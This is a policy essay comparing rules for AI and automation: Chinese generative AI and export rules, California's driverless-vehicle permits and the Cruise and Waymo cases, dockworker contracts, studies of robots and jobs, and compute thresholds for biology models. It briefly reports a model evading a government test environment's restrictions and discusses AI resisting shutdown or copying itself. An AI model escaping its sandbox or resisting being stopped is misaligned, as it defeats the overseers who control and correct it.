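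The assessments focus on what a service might tell people. РБК's *Китай ужесточил контроль над ИИ из-за угрозы авторитету Компартии*, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes rules from November 2025 that require developers to check thousands of training data samples, at least 96% of which must be safe. Unsafe material includes incitement to subvert the state, calls for violence and discrimination. Before launch, a chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of questions likely to produce subversive or discriminatory answers. A model that is very good at writing malware or designing its successor could still pass both tests.

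Under the 2023 measures, a Chinese manufacturer that trained the country's most capable model and used it only to run its own factories would not have to file anything, but a start-up with a much weaker chatbot would need an assessment if the chatbot could influence public opinion. The maker of the warehouse robot from the first section could fine-tune a large model to pack boxes without an assessment, but the AI company that supplied the model would need one to offer it as a popular chatbot. The measures probably apply to the household humanoid's spoken answers, but it is doubtful that loading a dishwasher counts as generating content.

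Drawing the line here makes sense if the main worry is what people read and hear, but it works poorly for dangers that arise before release. Reuters' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. The same could happen in a developer's own tests before a model is released.

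### Companions, agents and humanoids

Newer rules supervise some robots, mostly because of how those robots interact with people. Since 15 July 2026, separate measures have covered AI that imitates a human personality and offers continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that providers need a safety assessment before launch and another when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. They can't offer virtual partners or family members to children. Customer service, work assistants and scientific research are exempt, and Latham & Watkins thinks internal use probably is too.

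These measures would probably cover a care robot that chats with an elderly man every day as if it were his granddaughter, but not a factory robot that announces the next box. They are in some tension with AI Plus, which had encouraged AI for "emotional comfort and companionship" less than a year earlier.

On 2 December 2026 the industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. The robots would have to identify themselves as robots, get explicit confirmation before any intimate contact, and let users switch off the emotional mode with one touch. Manufacturers would have to encrypt biometric data and erase all data when they scrap a robot. The standard would also restrict emotional companionship and forbid robots from encouraging dependence. The public has until 9 December to comment, according to Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026).

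ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that this is one of nine planned mandatory standards, which also cover electrical and mechanical safety, and that the ministry has allowed 18 months for drafting. The ethics standard may therefore not be ready until mid-2028. The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are helping to write it. They know the machines well, but UBTech sells lifelike companions for up to about $137,000, so it has a direct interest in what counts as excessive companionship.

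Rules for AI agents reach further into industry. Under guidelines from May 2026, developers should detect and stop improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* describes mandatory standards, filing and product recalls for high-risk sectors such as healthcare, and self-regulation for low-risk ones. The guidelines also encourage 19 uses, including smart manufacturing and embodied robotics. Regulators have begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Because these rules depend on the sector and the agent's behaviour, an industrial system could face duties even if the public never uses it.

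A set of ethics rules from spring 2026 is the biggest exception to the line between public services and internal use, because the rules apply to research itself. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates them. Organisations whose AI projects pose ethical risks must submit those projects to an ethics committee, usually their own, which normally decides within 30 days and can later suspend or end a project. Some projects also need a second review by experts whom the authorities choose. Digital Watch's *China sets trial ethics rules for AI science and technology activities* lists these projects, which include models that can steer public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at risk.

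That last category could include a robot that decides for itself how to move around warehouse workers. A coding model trained with a thousand times as much compute might need only the ordinary review, or none if its developer saw no ethical risk.

### No cap on training, but a proposed threshold for exports

China appears to have no binding rule that caps a model's compute or capabilities during training or requires a licence for a very large training run. An ethics committee could stop a particular project, and companies that plan to serve the public must follow the rules on training data, but neither is a general limit on frontier AI. Chinese officials say they are still researching a broader AI law.

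Chinese authorities take the danger of advanced AI seriously. The internet regulator oversaw a 2024 safety framework that covered the risk of future AI copying itself, gathering resources and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said AI should "always remain under human control". So far, these statements have led to standards and duties for developers instead of a cap on advanced AI.

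China has proposed controlling AI exports with the thresholds that American states use. On 16 October 2026 the government proposed requiring licences to export the core technology of advanced models. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model would be covered if it took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on any of several measures. Exporters already have to register such transfers while the government considers the draft.

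No released Chinese model had reached 10^26 FLOP by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four had passed 2 trillion parameters. The difference arises because many Chinese models use only a small part of their network for each token, and only the active parameters count towards training compute. Take a hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, trained on 30 trillion tokens:

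6 × 50,000,000,000 × 30,000,000,000,000 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The model would need an export licence because of its size, although its training compute is less than a tenth of the compute threshold. Its developer could still train it, and later a larger model, for use in China.

The commerce ministry says the export rules would prevent misuse and help keep AI under human control. They would also protect Chinese companies' trade secrets, which in ChinaTalk's view is the main purpose of the controls on frontier models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

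### Chinese responses to American restrictions

Chinese officials have repeatedly objected to American technology restrictions. In December 2025, after Washington put a Chinese technology company on a security list, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security too far. When two senators proposed barring federal agencies from buying Chinese humanoids, Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese industry alliance, told the state-run Global Times that the proposal reflected American anxiety about competition and that such limits could hold back American innovation. He has a point about costs, since Morgan Stanley estimated that a supply chain for Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 humanoid would cost nearly three times as much without China.

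Four months after the American bar on new foreign-made mobile robots, China announced that exporters will need licences for certain high-performance legged robots from 29 December 2026. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026) lists the criteria, which include a weight of 80 kilograms with batteries, a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour, and a jump of 60 centimetres. A robot that meets any one of them needs a licence. Two-legged humanoids are mostly exempt, but the controls also cover software for training legged robots and technology such as dexterous hands.

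The commerce ministry justified this by citing military uses such as reconnaissance, and did not present it as retaliation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Head Topics' *China Tightens Export Controls on Advanced Robots Including Four-Legged Robot Dogs*, sees it as part of a wider effort to control technologies in which China leads. An American laboratory that wants a new, powerful Chinese robot dog may soon need permission from both governments.

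MERICS's *Embodied AI* (2026) finds that China's humanoid robot sector depends on AI chips and software from the American company Nvidia.

### Does China prefer applied AI to general AI?

Some of the evidence suggests that China's AI policy emphasizes practical applications. The only numerical targets in AI Plus are for adoption. The May guidelines on agents list "application-led" development among their principles, according to Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Weekly Bulletin (Issue 142 No.2, May 2026)* (2026). IFR's *China Makes “AI-Powered Robots” Core of National Strategy* (2026) interprets the five-year plan to mean that the government sees AI's main value in business and industry.

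But AI Plus also calls for basic research, new model architectures and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which suggests that China wants more than factory software. In September 2026 the technology company Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can get, so their smaller training runs don't show a lack of ambition.

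The documents indicate that China's government has made adoption its most measurable goal but also wants more capable general models. It has not chosen robots over frontier AI, and a treaty that capped training would require it to restrict something it currently promotes.

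## Driverless vehicles and automated ports

China's government promotes robots more energetically than almost any other, but it has twice stopped issuing permits for new driverless taxis. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports that regulators froze approvals for several months from late 2024, after residents of Wuhan protested that robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu would put taxi drivers out of work. Regulators froze approvals again in spring 2026, after more than 100 of Baidu's cars stalled in the city.

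A taxi that can only drive is narrow AI. The people who wanted these freezes were worried about jobs and about cars that stop in traffic, concerns that don't depend on a view about superintelligence. For similar reasons, some American rules on driverless vehicles and port cranes are already stricter than any that apply to frontier models.

### Permission to drive in one place

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles finished rewriting its rules on driverless vehicles. Under the department's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company can't offer driverless rides to the public until the department approves its application. Robotaxi companies also have to satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission (Inside Global Tech, 2026).

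Each permit covers an operational design domain, which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. A company might apply to drive on the streets of one city, at any hour, up to a certain speed, but not in snow. The company must list common conditions that the car can't handle reliably, such as fog or construction zones, and certify that the car is designed so that it can't drive itself outside its domain.

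The company must also describe its safety case, a documented argument that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident or injury. Aguirre wants the same kind of argument from AI developers. The evidence must cover functional safety, meaning what happens when a component such as a camera breaks. It must also cover the safety of the intended function, meaning what happens when every component works but the design isn't good enough, as when the camera detects a traffic cone but the software doesn't respond to it. The company must address AI safety, cybersecurity and daily operations as well, and the DMV can ask outside experts to review the argument. Aguirre would want the argument to give a probability of failure, but California doesn't set a number for this.

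Testing comes in stages, first with a safety driver and then without one. According to Mishra (2026), each stage requires 50,000 miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy truck. The lower figure doesn't prove much. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, estimates that human drivers have about 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the kinds of streets it uses. If crashes happen at random, a system exactly as dangerous as a human would finish a 50,000-mile stage without an injury crash with probability

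e^(−3.77 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

and one five times as dangerous would still do so about 39% of the time. The mileage weeds out terrible systems, and the DMV has to judge the rest from the safety case and from the company's records of hard braking, breakdowns and stalled cars.

A company that later wants to add freeways, drive in fog, extend its hours or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles an hour has to apply again, with an updated safety case and another 25,000 test miles, or 250,000 for a heavy truck. An AI company doesn't have to file a comparable application before giving a chatbot a web browser and a credit card.

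Once on the road, each car must record at least the 30 seconds before a collision. Because there is no driver to ticket, police send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if somebody was in danger. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to order its cars out. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* contrasts these rules with the lighter approach of at least 26 other states.

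### How Cruise and Waymo lost permission

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then tried to pull over with her pinned underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The California DMV said Cruise at first showed investigators only video from before the dragging, which Cruise denied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV pulls permits for Cruise's driverless cars over safety concerns* (2023).

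Three weeks after the crash, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public rides, effective immediately, but still allowed the company to test with a safety driver. The agency's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe performance and misrepresented safety information among the reasons. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

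The 2026 rules also let the DMV take smaller steps, such as shrinking a fleet, cutting its hours or putting a person back in the car. The agency can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning someone is substantially likely to be severely injured before an investigation could finish.

Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then suspended paid freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept serving city streets. The company said the recent construction-zone incidents involved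 no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

The DMV could do this without understanding why the software ignores closed lanes, because it can reduce the area a permit covers. But it acted late. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over the same fault, reported more than a dozen incursions to federal regulators in June, and returned to freeways later in the year. The fix failed, and construction workers were lucky that no one was hurt.

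### How safe are driverless taxis?

Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around five cities. The company compares their crashes with a benchmark for human drivers in the same places, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
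| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These are very good results, and some of the obvious objections don't make much difference. The human figures come from police reports, which miss many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This adjustment matters more, and may help explain why the reduction is 90% in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles.

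Waymo did the comparison itself, but there is other evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than for recent cars with modern driver assistance. Quartz (2026) reports that the research, part of it done with the reinsurer Swiss Re, has passed peer review.

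The more serious limits are gaps in Waymo's data. The benchmark excludes freeways, so these figures can't be used to answer the DMV's complaint. There is also little data on the worst crashes. Waymo had about three serious crashes where the benchmark predicts 58, which is convincing evidence of a reduction. But American drivers cause only a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered, and a single fatal accident with a road crew could change the comparison.

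Waymo's results also do not apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo's early crash rate in San Francisco was lower than that of human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's was much higher, so California was right to license each company separately.

Critics sometimes cite raw crash counts rather than crashes per mile. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 by mid-November. Without the mileage, we can learn little from this count except that Waymo has many cars on the road. Companies also have to report any contact that causes damage, however slight, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile an hour.

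### Trucks, Congress and a human in the cab

California banned driverless heavy trucks from its roads until April 2026, although Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill against them in 2023. The new rules let companies apply for permits to run the trucks, but only on specified routes and mostly not on residential streets. In August the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed, and days later the Department of Motor Vehicles gave the first test permits to the truck developers Aurora and Kodiak (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

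Congress is considering a narrower requirement for a human on board. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) describes the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill. The House transportation committee, not the full House as the title implies, approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May. The bill would require a human operator in any self-driving commercial vehicle that carries hazardous materials or mainly children, while ordinary freight such as furniture could travel with nobody in the cab.

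This rule is about preventing injury, since it covers the trips on which a crash would be worst and would save few drivers' jobs. To protect employment, a union would need the requirement to cover all freight. The Teamsters' lawsuit would have roughly that effect in California by keeping the trucks out.

The bill would also give the Department of Transportation two years to write a national safety standard. Manufacturers would have to certify, with a safety case, that their trucks are at least as safe as trucks with human drivers. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, anyone who drives a truck remotely would need a commercial licence and have to be in the United States or one of its territories. Courts would still decide who pays after a crash.

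A second bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, covers automated vehicles generally. It passed an early committee vote in February by 12 to 11, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. It would stop states from imposing even a partial ban on making automated driving systems or putting them on the market, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026). A state law that required a human driver would probably violate that provision. California's freeway restriction is a less clear case because it regulates how one company operates its cars, and judges would have to decide whether that counts as a partial ban.

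Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, and both expire with this Congress in January. For now, states decide where driverless vehicles may operate, while the federal government sets vehicle standards and collects crash reports. The Trump administration wants to relax some of those standards. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a proposal to allow highly automated cars without brake pedals. But the administration is also working on requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

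### Port cranes that need a worker

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts won a direct restriction on automation through a union contract, without legislation. Members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) struck for three days in October 2024 and returned to work with a pay rise of about 62% over six years, but the dispute over automation continued until January 2025. They ratified the full contract on 25 February 2025, with almost 99% in favour, and it runs until 30 September 2030.

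The contract keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that works without human interaction. Employers can introduce semi-automated equipment if they agree with the union on staffing and protections for workers. According to press accounts, an employer that adds a semi-automated crane must also add a worker.

Such cranes already work in a few eastern ports. They stack containers by themselves, and a remote operator takes over to lower a container onto a truck. One operator can oversee several cranes, which is a large part of their appeal to employers, so guaranteeing one worker per crane would cancel much of the saving. The port could still gain by stacking containers more densely and working more predictably.

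Opposition to port automation does not depend on how capable the machine is. In June 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association called off talks because a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automatic gate to admit trucks without union labour. The union objected because the gate did a job that people used to do. Reading a container number is simple for a computer, and no proposal to limit frontier AI would cover it.

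The contract has advantages as a way of drawing a line. Both sides know what a crane is and can see whether a person is operating it, and they can renegotiate when the contract expires. But it protects only the people it covers. On the West Coast, a different union accepted automation in its 2008 contract, and Los Angeles and Long Beach have highly automated terminals. Shippers and consumers also had no part in the negotiations, although they pay for slow ports. It is uncertain how much automation would help them, as the US Government Accountability Office (2024) found in *Port Infrastructure* that ports reported varied effects.

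Donald Trump sided with the union in December 2024, writing after a meeting with its leaders that the money saved by automation was nowhere near the harm it did to American workers. His administration has since made it easier to deploy driverless vehicles and opposed state rules on frontier AI, so his sympathy for dockworkers doesn't seem to reflect a general opposition to automation.

### What industrial robots did to jobs

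The best-known evidence that robots destroy jobs concerns machines like fenced welding arms, most of which used no AI. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied 722 American commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, between 1990 and 2007.

They couldn't simply check whether places with more robots lost more jobs, partly because they had no good local counts of robots. They used the fact that some industries, above all car making, adopted far more robots than others. In simplified form, a place's exposure is

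exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots it added per thousand workers)

Suppose carmakers add ten robots per thousand workers and other industries add none. A town with 20% of its jobs in car plants has an exposure of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and a town with 1% has an exposure of 0.1. If robots destroy jobs, employment should do worse in the first town.

That could still mislead, because American carmakers might have bought robots when their industry was already in trouble, and that trouble might have caused the job losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted American adoption from the spread of robots through the same industries in five European countries, where American carmakers' problems should matter much less. They also accounted for competition from Chinese imports and checked that the most exposed places hadn't already been following different trends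 before 1990.

"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the local population in work by about 0.39 percentage points, and wages by about 0.77%, compared with less exposed places. Robots also make goods cheaper for everybody, which offsets some of that loss elsewhere. Using a model of trade between areas, the paper estimated the national effect at 0.2 percentage points of employment and 0.42% of wages. If about 60% of people have jobs, there are some 1,670 people for every thousand workers, and 0.2% of them is 3.3, so each robot eliminated roughly three jobs. Over the whole period that came to perhaps 400,000 jobs, a small share of American employment but a heavy loss for the towns that depended on car plants.

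Other economists have looked elsewhere and found less damage, or none:

- Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, studied 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. Robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment, though low-skilled workers' share of it fell.
- In Germany, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found that new service jobs fully made up for the losses in manufacturing. Existing workers mostly kept their jobs and took on new tasks, while young people entering the labour market bore most of the cost.
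- Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots and Employment*, found that cheaper robots increased employment in Japan between 1978 and 2017.

Studies of individual companies often report even better effects on jobs, but they can mislead because firms that buy robots tend to grow, partly at their competitors' expense. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that French manufacturers that adopted robots hired more people but took business from those that hadn't, and employment across the industry fell.

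The American estimate is probably right for its time and place, but it does not apply everywhere. The German result suggests that institutions matter, since German firms and works councils had strong reasons to retrain existing employees. Applying any of these numbers to robotaxis is also risky, because welding arms spread over decades and took over only part of the work in a factory. A driverless truck takes over nearly all of a driver's job on the roads where it operates, and a software update can improve every truck in a fleet overnight.

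### Whether automation is the safe half

People who want to stop superintelligence often say that everyone can keep automation. That position is fairly sound on injuries. Driverless vehicles can kill people, but they do so on public roads, where a regulator can count the crashes and take the cars off the road. If Waymo's figures hold up, too much caution also leads to injuries, because people driving themselves on the same city streets have 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles than Waymo's cars do. This is a strong argument for lighter rules on city streets, but not on freeways, where nobody has yet shown a comparable benefit.

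The bargain offers much less to people worried about jobs. A cap on frontier training might delay better robots, but it wouldn't restore the gate clerk's job in Mobile, and the proposals to ban superintelligence would allow the machines behind the American job losses. MIRI's exemption for self-driving cars would spare carmakers from a limit on training, but it wouldn't help or hurt taxi drivers. Someone whose main fear is unemployment could reasonably reject the bargain, or accept it only with something like the dockworkers' contract.

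Automation's strongest claim to safety concerns loss of control. When California ordered Waymo off its freeways, the cars left. They had no plan to resist the order and no way to copy themselves to another company's servers. The Wuhan incident showed that a fleet can fail all at once, which a hundred human taxi drivers would never do, and an attacker who took over a fleet could do far worse than block traffic. Those are good reasons for cybersecurity rules and a way to stop every car safely. But a stalled taxi does not resist being towed, and the fear behind a ban on superintelligence is that a system would resist people's attempts to stop it.

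## Biology models: narrow systems under a stricter limit

Some biology models are at least as narrow as a driverless taxi, because they handle only DNA or protein sequences. A taxi failure usually does damage on only one street, but biosecurity experts fear that a few of these models could eventually help somebody cause a pandemic. From October 2023 to January 2025, the US government had a stricter reporting rule for models of this kind than for chatbots.

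### Two thresholds in one order

President Joe Biden issued the rule in an executive order on 30 October 2023. Developers had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning, who owned the finished model and how they protected it from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. The order didn't require developers to get permission to train or limit the size of a model.

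The duty applied to any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth as much. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored could reach the lower threshold in about six months, but would need about 500 years to reach the higher one.

The clause that sets the two figures doesn't explain why they differ. The most likely reason is that a model trained only on data about genes and proteins could become dangerous with far less computation than one that also has to learn unrelated subjects, such as French and tax law. An expert witness gave Canadian MPs roughly this explanation, according to openparliament.ca, though the witness hadn't drafted the order. Another part of the order, on weapons of mass destruction, puts particular emphasis on biological weapons.

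The size of existing models may also have mattered. According to CNAS (2023), an administration official said the government had chosen its threshold to exclude current models but cover the next generation. Biology models were much smaller than chatbots, so a single threshold for both would have excluded several generations of them. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found one model trained with more than 10^23 operations and more than a dozen within a factor of ten of that level. Training compute for these models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, a pace at which the largest would still have needed more than two years to reach 10^26.

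### Models above the lower threshold

The model that Epoch AI found above the threshold was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotech company BioMap Research. Biohub's *ESM3* describes a later protein model that took even more compute. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe a model that learned from 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, each of which counts as a token. They give its size as 40 billion parameters, so the rule of thumb from the first section puts its training compute at about

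6 × 40,000,000,000 × 9,300,000,000,000 ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a rough figure, because Evo 2 has a different design from most language models.

| Model | Material | Parameters | Training compute | Multiple of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 100 billion | About 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 |
| ESM3, largest version | Proteins | 98 billion | More than 10^24 FLOP | More than 10 |
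| Evo 2, larger version | DNA | 40 billion | About 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 22 |

All three are far below the general threshold, Evo 2 by a factor of about 45. But the lower threshold applied to very little in practice. The developers of xTrimoPGLM-100B had finished training it in China before Biden signed the order. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked.

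The order's wording also fit protein models poorly. It defined the models it covered as having "broad data", at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. ESMC 6B, another protein model, took 2.37 × 10^23 FLOP according to AlphaNeural's *ESMC 6B*, which would have put it over the compute threshold for biology models. But it has only 6 billion parameters, so it would not have met the definition. The permanent reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024) covered only the 10^26 threshold and left biology models to a separate survey. Encode, an advocacy group, supported a separate threshold for biology models but asked for a clearer definition.

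The word "primarily" left another gap. Epoch AI points out that a general model trained with 10^25 FLOP could learn from all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences and still have mostly text in its training data. It would be exempt from the lower threshold and too small for the higher one, though it might contain as much biological knowledge as a specialised model whose developer had to report it.

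President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) notes.

### Why a model that can't talk may still matter

Most of the debate about AI and biological weapons concerns chatbots, which might explain to a novice what experts already know. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argues that some specialised tools could instead help skilled people go beyond existing knowledge and make an attack deadlier. Such a tool doesn't need to process English, because its output is a biological design.

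Halstead stresses that most biological tools present limited risks, and that it is hard to know how much risk the others add. Novices are unlikely to use the tools successfully, since doing so requires scientific knowledge and programming. That protection may not last, because a general-purpose AI system could operate the tools for novices. The danger would then come from the combination, and a law under which each model is assessed separately might allow both.

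Biology models can already design working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) reports that 16 of 285 designs worked in the laboratory. Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that antibiotics can't treat. The experiment is good evidence that these models can do more than make predictions, but it involved a genome with only 11 genes and doesn't show that they could design a human pathogen. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* adds that a digital sequence is still several steps from a real threat. Somebody has to make it physically and test it, and governments can intervene at each step.

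### What replaced the reporting duty

No federal rule has replaced the lower threshold, so developers decide for themselves what to leave out of a model and who can use it. The Evo 2 team trained its model without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. Brixi and colleagues then found that the model predicted those genomes poorly and that its scores for proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well the proteins worked. For the version of its ESM3 model that anyone can download, EvolutionaryScale removed data on viruses and on some proteins from organisms on an official list of dangerous agents.

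These precautions are rare. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, mostly released since September 2024. Of the frontier language models in the set, 95% have documented safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the others. The safeguards may also be weak, since people who download a model can train it further and perhaps restore what its developers left out. A company that keeps a model on its own servers has more control. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users who want access to their most advanced capabilities. Few specialised models are offered that way, and only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's set are available solely through an online interface.

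The Trump administration's rules apply at a later stage, to the laboratory and the DNA supplier. In July 2026 it stopped federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the policy as saying purely computational research "is not prohibited" unless it involves "an entity of concern", such as certain foreign countries. Scientists can therefore design a new biological agent on a computer, but the policy applies if they plan to make one that meets its definition of dangerous. A group of government agencies will monitor how AI and biology develop together.

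In November the White House added a policy on synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from specialist companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. The policy applies to suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily to AI developers.

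Synthesis is a sensible place for a rule, because a design can't infect anybody until someone makes it, and screening applies whether or not AI produced the design. But the rule doesn't bind laboratories without federal funding, and the Congressional Research Service cites a government warning that current screening tools might not recognise some AI-designed sequences. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

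Other proposals address the models directly. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that the government's AI testing centre evaluate biological design tools, including non-commercial ones. Jaspreet Pannu, one of the scientists behind Evo 2, asked Congress for a law on gene synthesis and federal biosafety reforms that cover the use of AI to design biological agents (Pannu, 2025). Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic (*Silicon meets DNA*, Hindustan Times). The lab is meant to speed up medical research and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

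### Compute is a worse guide in biology

Epoch AI doubts that compute is the main limit on what biology models can do, because progress seems to depend more on the quantity and quality of data. It adds that compute might matter even less for abilities that people could misuse. Halstead expects the link between compute and risk to be weaker for biological tools than for chatbots, because biological tools differ so much from one another.

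The largest models offer some support for this view. Evo 2 used less than four times as much compute as xTrimoPGLM-100B, which finished training about 20 months earlier, so the record for training compute has grown far more slowly than the old eight- to tenfold trend. Meanwhile, researchers have kept producing useful models, most of them small.

A compute threshold can also cover a less risky model while exempting a riskier one. Evo 2's developers would have had to report it under Biden's rule, even though they left the viruses that worry people most out of its training data. A much smaller model trained on those viruses would have been exempt.

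A stricter limit would also burden research. Universities produce most published biology models, and they can afford training runs that reach a threshold of 10^23 operations. At the prices Heim and Koessler used for AI training in general, such a run costs about $70,000. Epoch AI's estimate for biology models is much higher, but still implies less than $1 million. Scientists have used Evo 2 to study the genetics of Alzheimer's disease and to look for harmful mutations in farm animals, and a rule that delayed such work would be a real loss. Testing can also be a problem. Halstead warns that a red team might have to use a tool to create a dangerous new design, and then run risky experiments to see whether the design works.

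But Biden's order required very little. Halstead counted only three known models above the lower threshold, and one of those, Meta's Galactica, was probably exempt because it was trained mostly on text. Developers had to report the tests they had done but did not have to stop work. A government that knows almost nothing about a field can reasonably ask the field's largest developers what they are building, even if size is a poor guide to danger.

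That is enough to justify a reporting duty, but not a ban or a licence at the same threshold. A stricter rule would be better based on what a model was trained on and what it can do. Halstead suggests that governments start by reviewing published research for signs of dangerous abilities, which requires no new experiments, and thinks they might eventually need to approve especially risky tools before publication. The reviews should stay confidential, since a list of the most dangerous tools would help people who want to misuse them.

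### What an exemption for narrow AI would let through

If Halstead is right, Wang and colleagues are too quick to say that task-specific AI presents no catastrophic risk of this kind. Evo 2 also shows that the word "narrow" is ambiguous. It handles only DNA, but its developers trained it by self-supervision, and it can be adapted to many biological tasks, much like a general-purpose model.

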